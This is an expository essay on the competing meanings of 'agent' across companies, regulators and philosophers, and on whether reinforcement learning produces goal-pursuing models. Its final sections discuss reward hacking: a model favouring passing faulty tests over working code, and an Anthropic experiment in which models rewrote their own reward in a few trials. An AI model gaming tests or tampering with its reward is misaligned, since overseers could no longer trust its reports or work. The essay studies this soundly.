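Anthropic and Google use "workflow" and "agent" in almost opposite ways. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, which follow a fixed path, from agents, which don't. Google defines an "agentic workflow" as a dynamic process in which an agent plans and acts autonomously, and calls an agent that follows rigid rules a "state machine agent". The fixed pipeline for repairing the shop's code is a workflow in Anthropic's terms and arguably a state machine agent in Google's.

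Google's glossary mixes the product and reinforcement-learning senses in entries besides "agent". It gives two meanings for "termination condition". In a product, the loop may stop because the agent has completed its goal, has run out of resources or has caused a problem that a person noticed. In reinforcement learning, an episode of tic-tac-toe stops when a player gets three in a row or the board is full. The entry for "action" gives only the reinforcement-learning meaning, while the next entry, "action space", describes the tools and permissions of a product. A reader who looks up both could easily miss the change in meaning.

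OpenAI's definition is much looser. Willison (2025) found it in the press pack for the company's developer conference that October, where an agent is "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user". The definition doesn't mention a model, tools or a loop, so a program that backs up someone's photos every night seems to qualify. It continues the older idea of a computer as an assistant. In a 1984 interview that Willison quotes, Steve Jobs predicted computers that would act as agents, as if there were "a little person inside that box". "On behalf of" also has a legal meaning, but describing a product this way in a press pack doesn't make it a legal agent.

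OpenAI hasn't used the word consistently for its own products either. In March 2025 it released a set of programming tools called the Agents SDK, which Willison considers close to his own definition. In July it called a feature that operates a web browser "ChatGPT agent".

These differences can produce disagreements that are mostly about words. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that the "year of agents" was more likely to be a decade. Willison, who had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before, noticed that Karpathy meant something like an employee or an intern, who remembers what people tell them and keeps learning on the job. Willison agreed that agents of that kind weren't coming in 2025. He meant coding agents that run tools in a loop, which people were already using, so both men could be right.

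### What official bodies mean by it

Governments need definitions to determine which systems their guidance covers. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's communications and media regulator, states that there is no consensus on what defines an agent. It says instead that agents commonly plan and act over several steps, with some independence, to achieve a goal defined by a user. It focuses on agents built on language models, but notes that others follow deterministic rules.

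IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what it is permitted to do, from its autonomy, which is how far it can decide when and how to act. An agent that can only read a database but plans its own search has a small action-space and a fair amount of autonomy. One that makes payments by following a detailed script has a large action-space and little autonomy. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that Singapore published a revised version of the framework in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

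NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model together with scaffolding software that gives the model tools for a range of "discretionary actions". NIST limited its request to systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves. A research assistant that reads web pages in a loop and writes a summary is an agent by Willison's definition, but it might fall outside NIST's request.

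In its reply to NIST in March 2026, Anthropic wrote that "AI agent" does not yet have a rigorous, settled definition. It called this a healthy sign in some ways, because developers are still trying out many designs. Six months earlier, Willison thought that engineers were finally agreeing on a meaning, but he warned that people outside engineering still used the word in many different ways.

The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of products that academic researchers compile, has to decide case by case. For the 2025 edition, Staufer and colleagues started from 95 candidates and included 30. Each had to meet four criteria for agency:

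- Autonomy: it can do most of a task without continuous input from the user.
- Goal complexity: it can pursue a high-level objective, such as "make money", by planning and breaking it into subgoals.
- Environmental interaction: it can choose tools and change things on a computer.
- Generality: it can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

For the second criterion, the researchers checked whether a product could reliably make at least three tool calls by itself and accept a task without step-by-step instructions. The criterion sounds a lot like planning in Ngo's list of traits, but passing this test is weak evidence of long-term planning. The shop repair took four tool calls, and it isn't comparable to a plan for making money. The test is still reasonable for deciding what goes into a catalogue.

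Staufer and colleagues say in a footnote that words such as "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computational processes and don't imply that the products have human-like intentions. By "autonomy" they mean operation without a person in the loop, which is close to Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 usage. Autonomy varies between products and with how people set them up. According to the AI Agent Index (2025) website, business products operate at level 1 or 2 of a five-level scale during design and at levels 3 to 5 once in use.

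The fixed pipeline for the shop's code shows how much the definitions differ:

| Definition | Is the fixed pipeline an agent? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | A programmer's code directs the steps |
| Willison | No | The model doesn't call tools in a loop |
| OpenAI, as Willison quotes it | Probably | It does work for the user without further help |
| Google | Arguably, as a state machine agent | It follows rigid rules |
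| IMDA | Doubtful | It acts over several steps but doesn't plan them |
| NIST | Doubtful | The model writes the new code, but a programmer chose every tool call |
| Staufer and colleagues | No | It can't choose its tools or adapt to other tasks |

### Training a model inside the loop

Arunkumar and colleagues describe LLM agents as a departure from reinforcement learning, because developers now concentrate on prompts, tools and the order of steps instead of training policies. This description fits ReAct and AutoGPT well, but several companies have since started using reinforcement learning to train their models on the same kind of loop that their products run.

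When OpenAI announced its coding agent Codex in May 2025, it said it had trained the underlying model with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks in various environments, partly so that the model would run tests repeatedly until they passed.

In a July 2025 technical report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI described how it trained its model Kimi K2 to use tools. Moonshot collected thousands of real tools and generated many more artificial ones. It had language models play the parts of users and tools in simulated tasks, kept the successful attempts and trained Kimi K2 to imitate them. It then used reinforcement learning. For programming tasks, it paired bug reports and proposed code changes from the website GitHub with automated tests.

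Training of this kind works roughly as follows:

1. A training program puts a copy of some faulty code into a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm outside.
2. It runs the model in the loop several times on the same task. The attempts differ because the choice of tokens is partly random.
3. It runs tests on the result of each attempt and gives a reward, such as 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.
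4. It adjusts the model's parameters in favour of the successful attempts.

There are several ways to do the last step. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, used one called group relative policy optimization for its R1 model in January 2025. It compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts at the shop repair pass the tests. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.7, and each failed attempt gets −0.25/0.43, or about −0.6. The training program raises the probability of every token the model wrote in the two successful attempts, including any pointless detours, and lowers it for those in the other six. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, no attempt differs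 from the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need tasks that the model sometimes completes and sometimes fails.

Training programs usually exclude the tools' output from this adjustment. The model didn't write "11 passed, 1 failed", so there is no reason to make it more likely to write that. This follows Sutton and Barto's boundary between agent and environment, with the model as the agent and the tools as part of its environment.

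The model can call a test suite as a tool, which adds the results to the history for the model to read. The training program can also run a test suite after the attempt and use the result as a reward, which needn't appear in the history. It may also use tests that the model never sees.

In January 2026, Moonshot described how it trained Kimi K2.5, a model that can divide a job among sub-agents. The training adjusted the coordinating model and kept the sub-agents fixed. Each sub-agent uses tools to carry out a task, so it is an LLM agent. But in the coordinating model's reinforcement-learning problem, the sub-agents are part of the environment.

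A model trained this way and used in a coding product is therefore an agent in two senses. It was the RL agent during training, and with its scaffold it is now an LLM agent. The second sense doesn't depend on the first, since a model that had only learned to imitate good examples could run in the same scaffold, repair the same bug and be just as much an LLM agent. How the training affected the model's goals, if it has any, is a further question.

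## Systems on which the definitions disagree

Most systems fit fewer of the definitions than a coding agent trained by reinforcement learning does, and some fit a definition only if we describe them in a particular way.

The table below compares six systems. Three appeared earlier: the two-line table for the corridor, the fixed pipeline that repairs a shop's code, and the coding agent that does the same job in a loop. The other three are a thermostat that turns the heating on below 20°C, a pretrained language model that only continues text, and AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself.

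| System | RL agent? | Intentional agent? | Minimal agent? | Goal-pursuer? | LLM agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | If someone sets up the problem | Only on Dennett's view | No | No | No |
| Lookup table | Yes | Only on Dennett's view | No | No | No |
| AlphaZero with its search | Yes | Disputed | No | No | No |
| Pretrained language model | If someone sets up the problem | Disputed | No | No | No |
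| Scripted workflow | If someone sets up the problem | Disputed for the model inside it | No | No | No |
| Coding agent | Yes (the model) | Disputed | No | Open | Yes (model and scaffold) |

Anyone can make an existing device count as an RL agent by writing a reinforcement-learning problem around it. For the thermostat, the states could be room temperatures, the actions could be "heating on" and "heating off", and the reward could drop by 1 for every degree the room is away from 20°C. The thermostat then follows a policy in a Markov decision process, although nothing about it has changed. We could do the same for the pipeline.

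Pretraining a language model differs from reinforcement learning because the model's output never affects what it receives next. The next word of the training text stays the same whatever probabilities the model gives. When the model writes its own text, its output does affect its next input, so developers can treat the tokens as actions and add a reward, as they do in later training.

### Beliefs, norms and scope

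A realist about beliefs and desires would say the thermostat and the two-line table have neither, since they have no separate states to combine. AlphaZero comes closer to having them. Its neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The tree search uses the rules of the game to try out sequences of moves, concentrating on the promising ones, and AlphaZero plays the move the search tried most often. It therefore combines an estimate of which positions are good with a model of which moves lead to them, much as a desire and a belief combine to explain an action.

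Many philosophers would require more than this. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung notes that in the Davidsonian tradition the reasons must belong to the system itself, and a calculation somewhere inside it may not count. He proposes that a system is an intentional agent if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them, but he leaves open whether a system could qualify with less. AlphaZero can't reflect on why it should win, but O'Brien's cat, which O'Brien counts as an intentional agent, probably can't reflect on why it should catch pigeons either.

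Following Dennett, Dung suggests that we can best predict a sufficiently complex pretrained language model by ascribing to it the goal of accurate text prediction. This works token by token, but it could mislead someone who expects the model to pursue accuracy as an outcome. A system that had the goal of making its future predictions accurate would have a reason to write dull, repetitive text, because such text is easy to predict. Pretraining gives a model no incentive to do this, since the model can't influence the text it has to predict.

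None of the six systems is a minimal agent. In *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024), Xabier Barandiaran, who helped write the three conditions for minimal agency, and Lola Almendros conclude that ChatGPT fails all of them. People and machines keep it running, so it doesn't sustain itself as an individual. The error measure used to train it came from outside, and nothing it does puts its own existence at risk, so it has no norms of its own. It also responds to prompts rather than starting an interaction.

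Barandiaran and Almendros say that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it. This evidence looks weak for coding agents, which can run the tests, read that one has failed and correct their own work. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that loops and tools move some of the initiative to the model, because it responds to text it wrote itself. Their main objection still applies, since a coding agent that fixes every bug does nothing to keep itself in existence. The thermostat's norm also comes from outside, from whoever set the dial.

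Barandiaran and Almendros argue from one school of thought about the mind. They acknowledge that if thinking means drawing inferences from internal representations, it is hard to deny that systems like ChatGPT are agents.

During a game, AlphaZero has several properties of a system that pursues goals. It chooses moves for their results, compares alternatives and finds another route when its opponent blocks the first. But its model, like the ordinary chess program's, covers only the board. The coding agent's model has learned from text about computers, companies and people, so it might well represent the people who could switch it off. Whether the agent works towards anything beyond the current repair depends on what training did to the model, and we can't infer that from the loop or the name of the training method.

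### Which part is the agent?

The table assigns labels to whole systems, but "the agent" could refer to several parts of the same product. For the coding agent, the main candidates are:

- the weights, which are the model's parameters stored as a file of numbers;
- the policy, which selects an output after each history;
- the model together with its scaffold;
- the character that the model's text presents, such as a polite and careful programmer.

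Weights do nothing by themselves, so a policy also needs a way of choosing outputs. A developer who switches from sampling tokens to always taking the most probable one changes the policy without changing the weights. Much can depend on this choice. AlphaZero uses its network together with a search, but the same network can play without the search by making the move it rates most highly. The network and search together certainly plan ahead, but we would have to study the network to find out whether it plans ahead on its own.

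Philosophers have asked the same question about chatbots. Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) lists four candidates that David Chalmers considers: the model, the hardware that runs it, a "virtual instance" of the model spread over several machines, and a thread. A thread is a series of hardware instances that pass the earlier conversation along, so the tenth reply may come from a different machine than the ninth. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* explains the idea with an online shopping cart, which is real and keeps its contents even though no single computer holds it.

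Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours the thread. He argues that people talk to "quasi-agents", virtual entities that have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires and are bound to the memory of a conversation. Congdon thinks the search for a physical location will fail, and that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a quasi-belief is a belief. *The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity, including around the instance, the model or the persona.

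The choice affects what we should expect from a system. Suppose a company uses one model to run 1,000 repairs at the same time, each in a separate thread with its own history. If a goal exists only because a prompt describes it, the threads have 1,000 different goals, and each goal disappears when its thread ends. If training gave the model a lasting tendency, such as a preference for passing tests over writing code that works, all 1,000 threads are likely to share it, as are later threads that use the same weights. The prompt and the scaffold help predict what a single repair will do, but the weights matter more for predicting a pattern across all the repairs.

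If a pretrained model continues a story about a spy who plans an escape, the spy has a goal within the story. The model may need to track that goal to write convincing dialogue, but it doesn't follow that the model has the goal itself. If a scaffold turned the spy's decisions into commands on a real computer, however, the plan would have real effects, whether we attributed it to the spy or the model.

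A group of components can also appear to have a goal that none of them has alone. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) discusses a common reinforcement-learning design called actor-critic. The critic tries to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward.

Suppose action A gives a reward of 4 and action B gives 2, but the critic first predicts 3 for A and 5 for B. The actor chooses B and receives 2, so the critic lowers its prediction for B to 2. The actor then chooses A and receives 4, the critic raises its prediction for A to 4, and the actor keeps choosing A. The critic adjusts its predictions to reduce their error and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction, yet together they end up with the highest reward.

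Jørgensen and colleagues argue that we can treat the pair as a single agent that maximises reward when this simpler model faithfully represents the more detailed one. We can check whether it does. If the critic had started with a prediction of 1 for A, this simple pair would have chosen B, learned that B brings 2, and kept choosing it. The simpler model would then have predicted the wrong action, unless the actor occasionally tried A anyway.

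### Agency relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that we can't measure a system's agency without first choosing a reference frame. It adapts the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues into four conditions, and claims that each depends on a choice the system doesn't determine.

The first condition is a boundary between the agent and its surroundings. For the thermostat, we could draw this boundary around the metal strip that bends as the room warms, around the strip and its switch, or around the whole heating system. If we also include the person who sets the dial, the target of 20°C comes from inside the boundary. For a program that uses a neural network, the boundary could include every layer and the random number generator, or just the last few layers.

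Second, the agent has to be the source of its actions. A wall hit by a wrecking ball falls over, but it would be odd to call the wall the source of its fall. Abel and colleagues cite a method for finding agents in a diagram of causes and effects. Its result depends on which variables the diagram includes. A diagram with only "room temperature" and "heating on" might show the thermostat as a decision-maker, while one that tracks each movement of the metal might show only physical causes and effects.

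The third condition is having a goal. Even a broken thermostat that always gives the same output could have the goal of giving that output, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. The zero reward in the corridor raised the same difficulty. Abel and colleagues conclude that we need a further principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones.

The last condition is adaptivity, meaning that what the system receives changes what it does. The thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it's warm, but it always follows the same two-line table. A fixed policy like this is adaptive if acting differently at different temperatures counts as adapting, but not if the table itself has to change.

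Abel and colleagues describe these choices as arbitrary. They also say that their argument is purely philosophical, that they haven't defined a reference frame mathematically, and that nobody yet knows which principles for choosing one are defensible. This raises the question of whether agency itself is arbitrary.

Agency is relative to something, but claims about it can still be correct, just as claims about speed can. A passenger walking forward on a train going 100 km/h might be moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, and which one we need depends on what we want to know.

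A practical question can settle the frame for a thermostat in the same way. Suppose we want to know whether a room will stay at 20°C if someone opens a window. On a mild day, a broken thermostat that runs the heating for 15 minutes of every hour may keep the room at 20°C, and "it wants the room at 20°C" then fits it as well as it fits a working one. With the window open, the working thermostat runs the heating for longer, while the broken one keeps to its 15 minutes and the room cools. Once we have asked this question, which thermostat adjusts to the cold depends on how they behave, not on how we choose to describe them.

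Jørgensen and colleagues give a more formal version of this test. They point out that anything counts as a rational agent if its utility is constant. Describing something this way leads to no false predictions, but also to no useful ones. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy would differ under some change to the rest of the causal model.

Our two-line table fails this test by itself, because it stays the same when someone moves the exit. The table combined with the Q-learning that produced it passes, because moving the exit before training leads to a different table. Both results are correct, but the first is about what the finished table will do, and the second is about what training would have produced in a different corridor.

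Comparisons between systems should draw the boundary in the same way for each. If we count training as part of AlphaZero but not as part of a coding agent, some of the difference we find comes from that choice. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), a preprint that relies on its own theory of how to divide systems into layers, likewise makes comparisons only when these choices match.

Some disagreements about agency remain after we have chosen a frame. Barandiaran and colleagues required an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings without an observer's help. Abel and colleagues require only that the system have a boundary, which they show observers can draw in many places. A thermostat can meet this weaker condition in some frames, but it fails the original in all the frames we have considered because it doesn't produce or maintain itself. Anyone who thinks self-maintenance is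 essential to agency disagrees with Abel and colleagues about what agency is, and drawing a different boundary around the thermostat won't resolve that.

### Degrees instead of yes or no

Several writers would replace the single question "is it an agent?" with a set of scores. Dung uses five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness: the system seeks certain states in many situations. At a high level, it also represents how valuable different outcomes are and how its actions lead to them.
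- Autonomy: it can start acting without someone's prompt, and relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in.
- Efficacy: it affects the world without a person in between.
- Planning: it can work towards distant results, and has learned that some steps are useful only for what they make possible later.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons, in the demanding sense that involves beliefs and reflection.

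Dung treats minimal goal-directedness as necessary for all the other dimensions of agency. A robot that moves at random may need no help and have large effects on its surroundings, but he wouldn't call it an agent. A pocket calculator isn't one either, because it doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any particular state.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores a system's autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality from 0 to 5, giving regulators a profile that helps them match their oversight to the system. It doesn't require anything like human mental states. The efficacy score combines how much a system can change with where it acts, so a system with a small effect on the physical world scores 3, the same as one with complete control of a simulation. A system with little autonomy might need only periodic reviews, while a highly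 autonomous one might need constant monitoring and a way for people to override it.

For Bent, a system must meet three requirements to count as an agent. It must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals by planning over several steps, and keep track of the state of its environment between interactions. Bent then rates systems that qualify at one of three levels on environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence, learning and autonomy. Simple chatbots don't meet the requirements, and language models with tools are borderline, depending on how developers build them.

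The threshold is hard to apply consistently. Bent says that an agent's goals should adapt to its environment and not be fixed targets for optimisation. A strict reading excludes AlphaZero, whose goal is always to win, yet Bent accepts a robot vacuum cleaner whose main objective is always to clean. Bent also excludes older expert systems, partly because they don't learn. But learning isn't one of the three requirements, and the vacuum cleaner can't improve with experience either.

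### Scoring AlphaZero and the coding agent

Dung's dimensions are the most useful for our purpose because they include intentionality. He doesn't score these two systems himself, but his criteria suggest something like this:

| Dimension | AlphaZero with its search | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | High: it compares moves by the results it expects | At least minimal: it keeps working towards the requested result when a step fails |
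| Autonomy | Mixed: it learned its play by itself, but waits for someone to start a game | Mixed: it learned most of what it uses, but waits for a task |
| Efficacy | Low: it affects only a game | Low under supervision, higher if nobody checks its changes |
| Planning | Clear, but only within a game | At least minimal: training rewarded steps that pay off later |
| Intentionality | No sign of reflection on its reasons | Open: it can write about reasons, but this may not show that it acts on them |

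The evidence for these judgments varies. Dung notes that AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, simulates possible games, which is enough to show that it can plan to some degree. We can't tell from the coding agent's design whether its model compares outcomes internally. The autonomy scores depend on how strictly we apply the criterion. Dung says that ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy because it waits for a prompt. But a coding agent may take fifty steps after a single prompt, and AlphaZero also needs someone to start the game.

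According to Dung, one system has higher agency than another overall if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. AlphaZero appears from the two designs to score higher on goal-directedness, while an unsupervised coding agent scores higher on efficacy. So neither has higher agency overall, and anyone who says that one does must be referring to a particular dimension.

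Adding up the scores would hide this. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel publish the following profiles but don't total them. The last column is simple addition:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 14 |

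By this total, an early chatbot is more of an agent than a program that searches future moves for a win. Most of the chatbot's lead comes from generality, which has little to do with whether it pursues outcomes. The scores also aren't suited to addition, because there is no reason to treat a step from 1 to 2 in generality as equal to a step from 1 to 2 in efficacy.

Some of the individual scores are also open to question. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 3 for goal complexity, which means it can break a complex goal into subgoals, but they also say it lacks the reasoning to do this when goals are complex enough. They classify environments as simulated, physical, or "mediated", where a person has to carry out or act on the system's output. A coding agent that deletes a company's live database doesn't fit any of these categories well. AlphaZero's score for generality depends on whether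 we assess the learning method or a trained network. The method mastered three board games, which suggests a 2, but each network plays only one, which suggests a 1.

A profile can prevent equivocation if an argument uses its separate scores. For example, someone might call a product an agent and conclude that it acts for reasons. In Dung's terms, the evidence for the label might be a high score for efficacy, while the conclusion is about intentionality, so the gap is easy to see. Bent avoids the same inference by calling the scale "agenticness" and stating that it doesn't measure agency in the philosophical sense.

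The names of the dimensions can still change meaning within an argument. A backup program that runs every night on fixed rules needs hardly any oversight, so it is quite autonomous in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's sense. It has learned nothing, so it is not highly autonomous in Dung's. Someone might call the program highly autonomous in the first sense, then conclude that it forms goals its designers never gave it because highly autonomous systems do. They would be using "autonomous" in two senses, the same mistake people can make with "agent".

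## Does reinforcement learning produce goal-pursuers?

Whether the coding agent is a goal-pursuer depends on what training did to its model. One short argument would give an answer without anyone looking at the model:

1. Reinforcement learning trains agents.
2. Agents pursue goals.
3. So the networks that reinforcement learning trains pursue goals.

The first premise is true by definition if "agent" means an RL agent, which is whatever selects the actions, and the second is true by definition if it means a goal-pursuer. But the conclusion follows only if "agent" means the same thing in both premises. If it means "RL agent" in both, the second premise is false, because the two-line table from the corridor selects actions but doesn't pursue a goal. If it means "goal-pursuer" in both, the first premise restates the conclusion.

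The alignment researcher Alex Turner says he accepted something like this argument, crude as it may look, throughout his PhD on reinforcement learning theory. He believed that reinforcement learning tends to create agents, unlike supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labeled with the correct answers. He hadn't seen anyone question this.

### Saying "policy" instead

In 2023, Turner proposed that people thinking about AI risk call a trained network a "policy" unless they have a specific reason to think it is an agent. He compared calling it an agent without such a reason to a detective picking a suspect at random and calling them "criminal". He accepted "agentic" for a network that plans internally towards a goal it represents, such as the number of diamonds it predicts will exist, but only after someone has found that it works this way.

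Turner asks which ways of training a fixed design, such as a language model with 48 layers, are most likely to produce internal planning. In early 2022 he would have said reinforcement learning. But every method he was comparing works by making small changes to the parameters, and it isn't obvious why the changes from reinforcement learning should add up to planning when those from next-word prediction don't. The name "reinforcement learning" isn't evidence that they do, since researchers were already using it in 1995, long before they could have studied this question in large networks.

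He then lists five pieces of evidence that don't depend on the name:

- Developers use reinforcement learning for video games and robots, and it works. These tasks seem to call for autonomous action. Turner considers this weak evidence.
- Reinforcement learning can strengthen behaviour that nobody knows how to demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip. He suspects that this only means it can provide feedback in more situations.
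- In many algorithms, what the policy does now affects the data it trains on next. This might favour policies that set up their own later behaviour, but Turner calls his thoughts on this vague.
- A study of language models reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback made them express more desire for power. Turner had only skimmed it and thought it might persuade him.
- Humans and other animals seem to learn partly by something like reinforcement learning, and humans sometimes pursue goals. He counts this as some evidence.

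The last item is hard to weigh because brains also learn by prediction and imitation, and evolution built a lot into them before any learning started.

Turner still suspects that reinforcement learning combines abilities a model gained in pretraining so that the model pursues goals. But he doesn't think reinforcement learning is much more dangerous than other training methods, and he warns that a model with only pretraining could also seek power.

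Some readers who accepted Turner's warning still wanted to keep the word "agent". One preferred to say "an RL agent isn't necessarily planning ahead towards goals" and correct the intuition each time, because changing a whole field's vocabulary would take a great deal of effort. "Policy" can also be ambiguous. AlphaZero chooses its moves with a tree search that uses a "policy network", so calling the whole program a policy gives it almost the same name as one of its parts. In problems with several agents, "policy" can't always replace "agent", because ten warehouse robots might all run copies of one policy and we would still want to say that there are ten agents.

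Another commenter offered a better argument for the link than anything on Turner's list. Pretraining grades every prediction, so a document of 1,000 tokens produces about 1,000 separate corrections, and any learned goal that interferes with the model's predictions soon increases its loss. Reinforcement learning often grades only the result. A coding attempt of 1,000 tokens may receive a single score, which leaves the model much freer in how it reaches that result. To earn any reward, it has to take steps that are useful only for what they make possible later, so representing a goal could help. This mechanism is plausible and would apply just as well if researchers called the network a "controller" rather than an "agent". It also suggests that the sparseness of the feedback matters more than whether a method counts as reinforcement learning.

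Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of replies in which the better one is labelled, and doesn't use reinforcement learning. In theory it has the same best solution as the usual method of reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the two methods shape models in similar ways, whether a model becomes a goal-pursuer doesn't depend on whether its training counts as reinforcement learning.

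### A philosophical defence of the first premise

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that researchers are right to call reinforcement-learning systems agents and not to use the word for supervised-learning systems. He starts from Dretske's view that learning can give an internal state control over behaviour because of what the state indicates.

Butlin thinks this view is too broad. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned from labelled pictures to sort images into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connected that pattern to the output "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

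According to Butlin, the difference is that AlexNet's learning takes no account of what its outputs lead to. Its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. A program learning to play Atari games, on the other hand, may have to make a move that scores nothing because it leads to a position where higher scores are available. On Butlin's "instrumental view", an entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

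- At least some of its outputs depend on its inputs, and a process that involves learning made them do so.
- Information about how outputs change later inputs influences that process, which functions to promote a specific form of feedback over whole episodes.

He applies this to a range of systems:

| System | Agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning program | Yes | It passes credit for a reward back to the earlier actions that led to it |
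| Program that learns a model of its environment and searches ahead | Yes | It picks actions for the later rewards it predicts |
| Planner with a model from its programmer | No | It hasn't learned anything |
| Program that learns which of several slot machines pays best | No | Its choices don't change the situation it faces next |
| Reinforcement-learning system after training has ended | Yes | Its outputs still result from the right kind of learning |
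| Supervised copy of a reinforcement-learning system | No | Its own learning ignored the consequences of its outputs |
| Pretrained language model | No | Its predictions never affected its inputs during training |

The supervised copy may behave exactly like the original, so agency in this sense depends partly on a system's history. For Butlin, the corridor program is still an agent if we stop its learning once it always goes right, but a program with the same two rules typed in by a programmer is not. Yet both programs would keep going right and hit the wall if someone moved the exit.

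Butlin's account only partly repairs the argument. If "agent" has his meaning throughout, both premises are defensible, and it follows that networks that learn by reinforcement have goals. But a goal, in his sense, is a standard that the system's training gives it, by which its actions can succeed or fail. He says that he isn't trying to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. Even a simple program with no model of its surroundings can have a goal in Butlin's sense, so knowing that a system has one tells us little about what it would do in an unfamiliar situation.

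The account also has the awkward result that whether reinforcement learning on single replies could make a chatbot an agent depends on what counts as an action. If each token is an action, earlier tokens change what the model reads next, and the training could make it an agent. If the whole reply is one action, the problem resembles choosing between slot machines, and the training couldn't make it an agent. Butlin mentions this kind of training but doesn't say which description is right. A coding model that learns over dozens of tool calls is a much clearer case of an agent, because each call changes what it sees next.

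In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) says that reinforcement-learning systems in general satisfy plausible conditions for "minimal agency". His 2022 paper uses that term for the most basic line between agents and everything else, and sets aside Barandiaran and colleagues' biological account. He also argues that systems that use a model of their environment to search forward are capable of something we may reasonably call action for reasons. This claim comes closer to the risk argument, because forward search is a kind of planning, and planning is one of the properties of a goal-pursuer. But only some reinforcement-learning systems search forward. Q-learning doesn't, and somebody would have to examine a large language model's network to find out whether it does.

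### Do trained networks want reward?

Like "agent", the word "reward" can mislead people. Textbooks say that an RL agent's aim is to maximise reward, and in everyday English a reward is something people want. Readers can easily conclude that a trained network wants reward, and that a clever enough one would seize whatever produces it.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this doesn't follow. In the algorithms he has in mind, reward is a number that the training program uses to change the network, making some behaviour more likely in similar situations. He suggests calling it a "cognition-updater" to avoid the pleasant associations of "reward". Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever was going on in the network at the time, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. On Turner's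 account, a robot that later worked out what the button does would have no reason to press it, because pressing it would turn the robot into one that presses buttons, which wouldn't get any trash put away.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce networks that seek reward, just as evolution selected for passing on genes but produced humans who mostly care about other things. Training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours seeking reward, the goal and red things equally.

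Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms eventually find the policy that earns the most reward. Turner points out that they require the learner to try every action in every situation, again and again. A person who learned like that would have to try cocaine, and a robot would probably destroy itself before it found the best policy.

In the comments on the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the things that accompany reward rarely match it perfectly. Suppose a coding model gets a reward of 1 whenever the tests pass, and in 5 of every 100 tasks the tests are faulty and reject correct code. Over 100 tasks, a model that always writes correct code earns 95, while one that does whatever makes the tests pass can earn 100, so training will tend to favour the second model. Christiano expects a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world to do better by choosing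 actions it expects to lead to reward than by just trying to complete the task.

Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that a system may come to care about the task from its first few examples, before it meets any case where task and reward differ. If it is smart enough by then to see that exploring those cases would change what it cares about, it may avoid them. This requires a rather sophisticated learner. In ordinary training, the training program rather than the model chooses the tasks, so a coding model can't easily avoid the faulty tests.

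The coding example also has three possible targets: working code, passing tests and the number that the training program records. Christiano's argument gives a good reason to expect a shift from working code to passing tests. Passing tests and the recorded number differ as targets only when the model can change the record directly. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks they could exploit in milder ways, then gave them the chance to rewrite their own reward. The models did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

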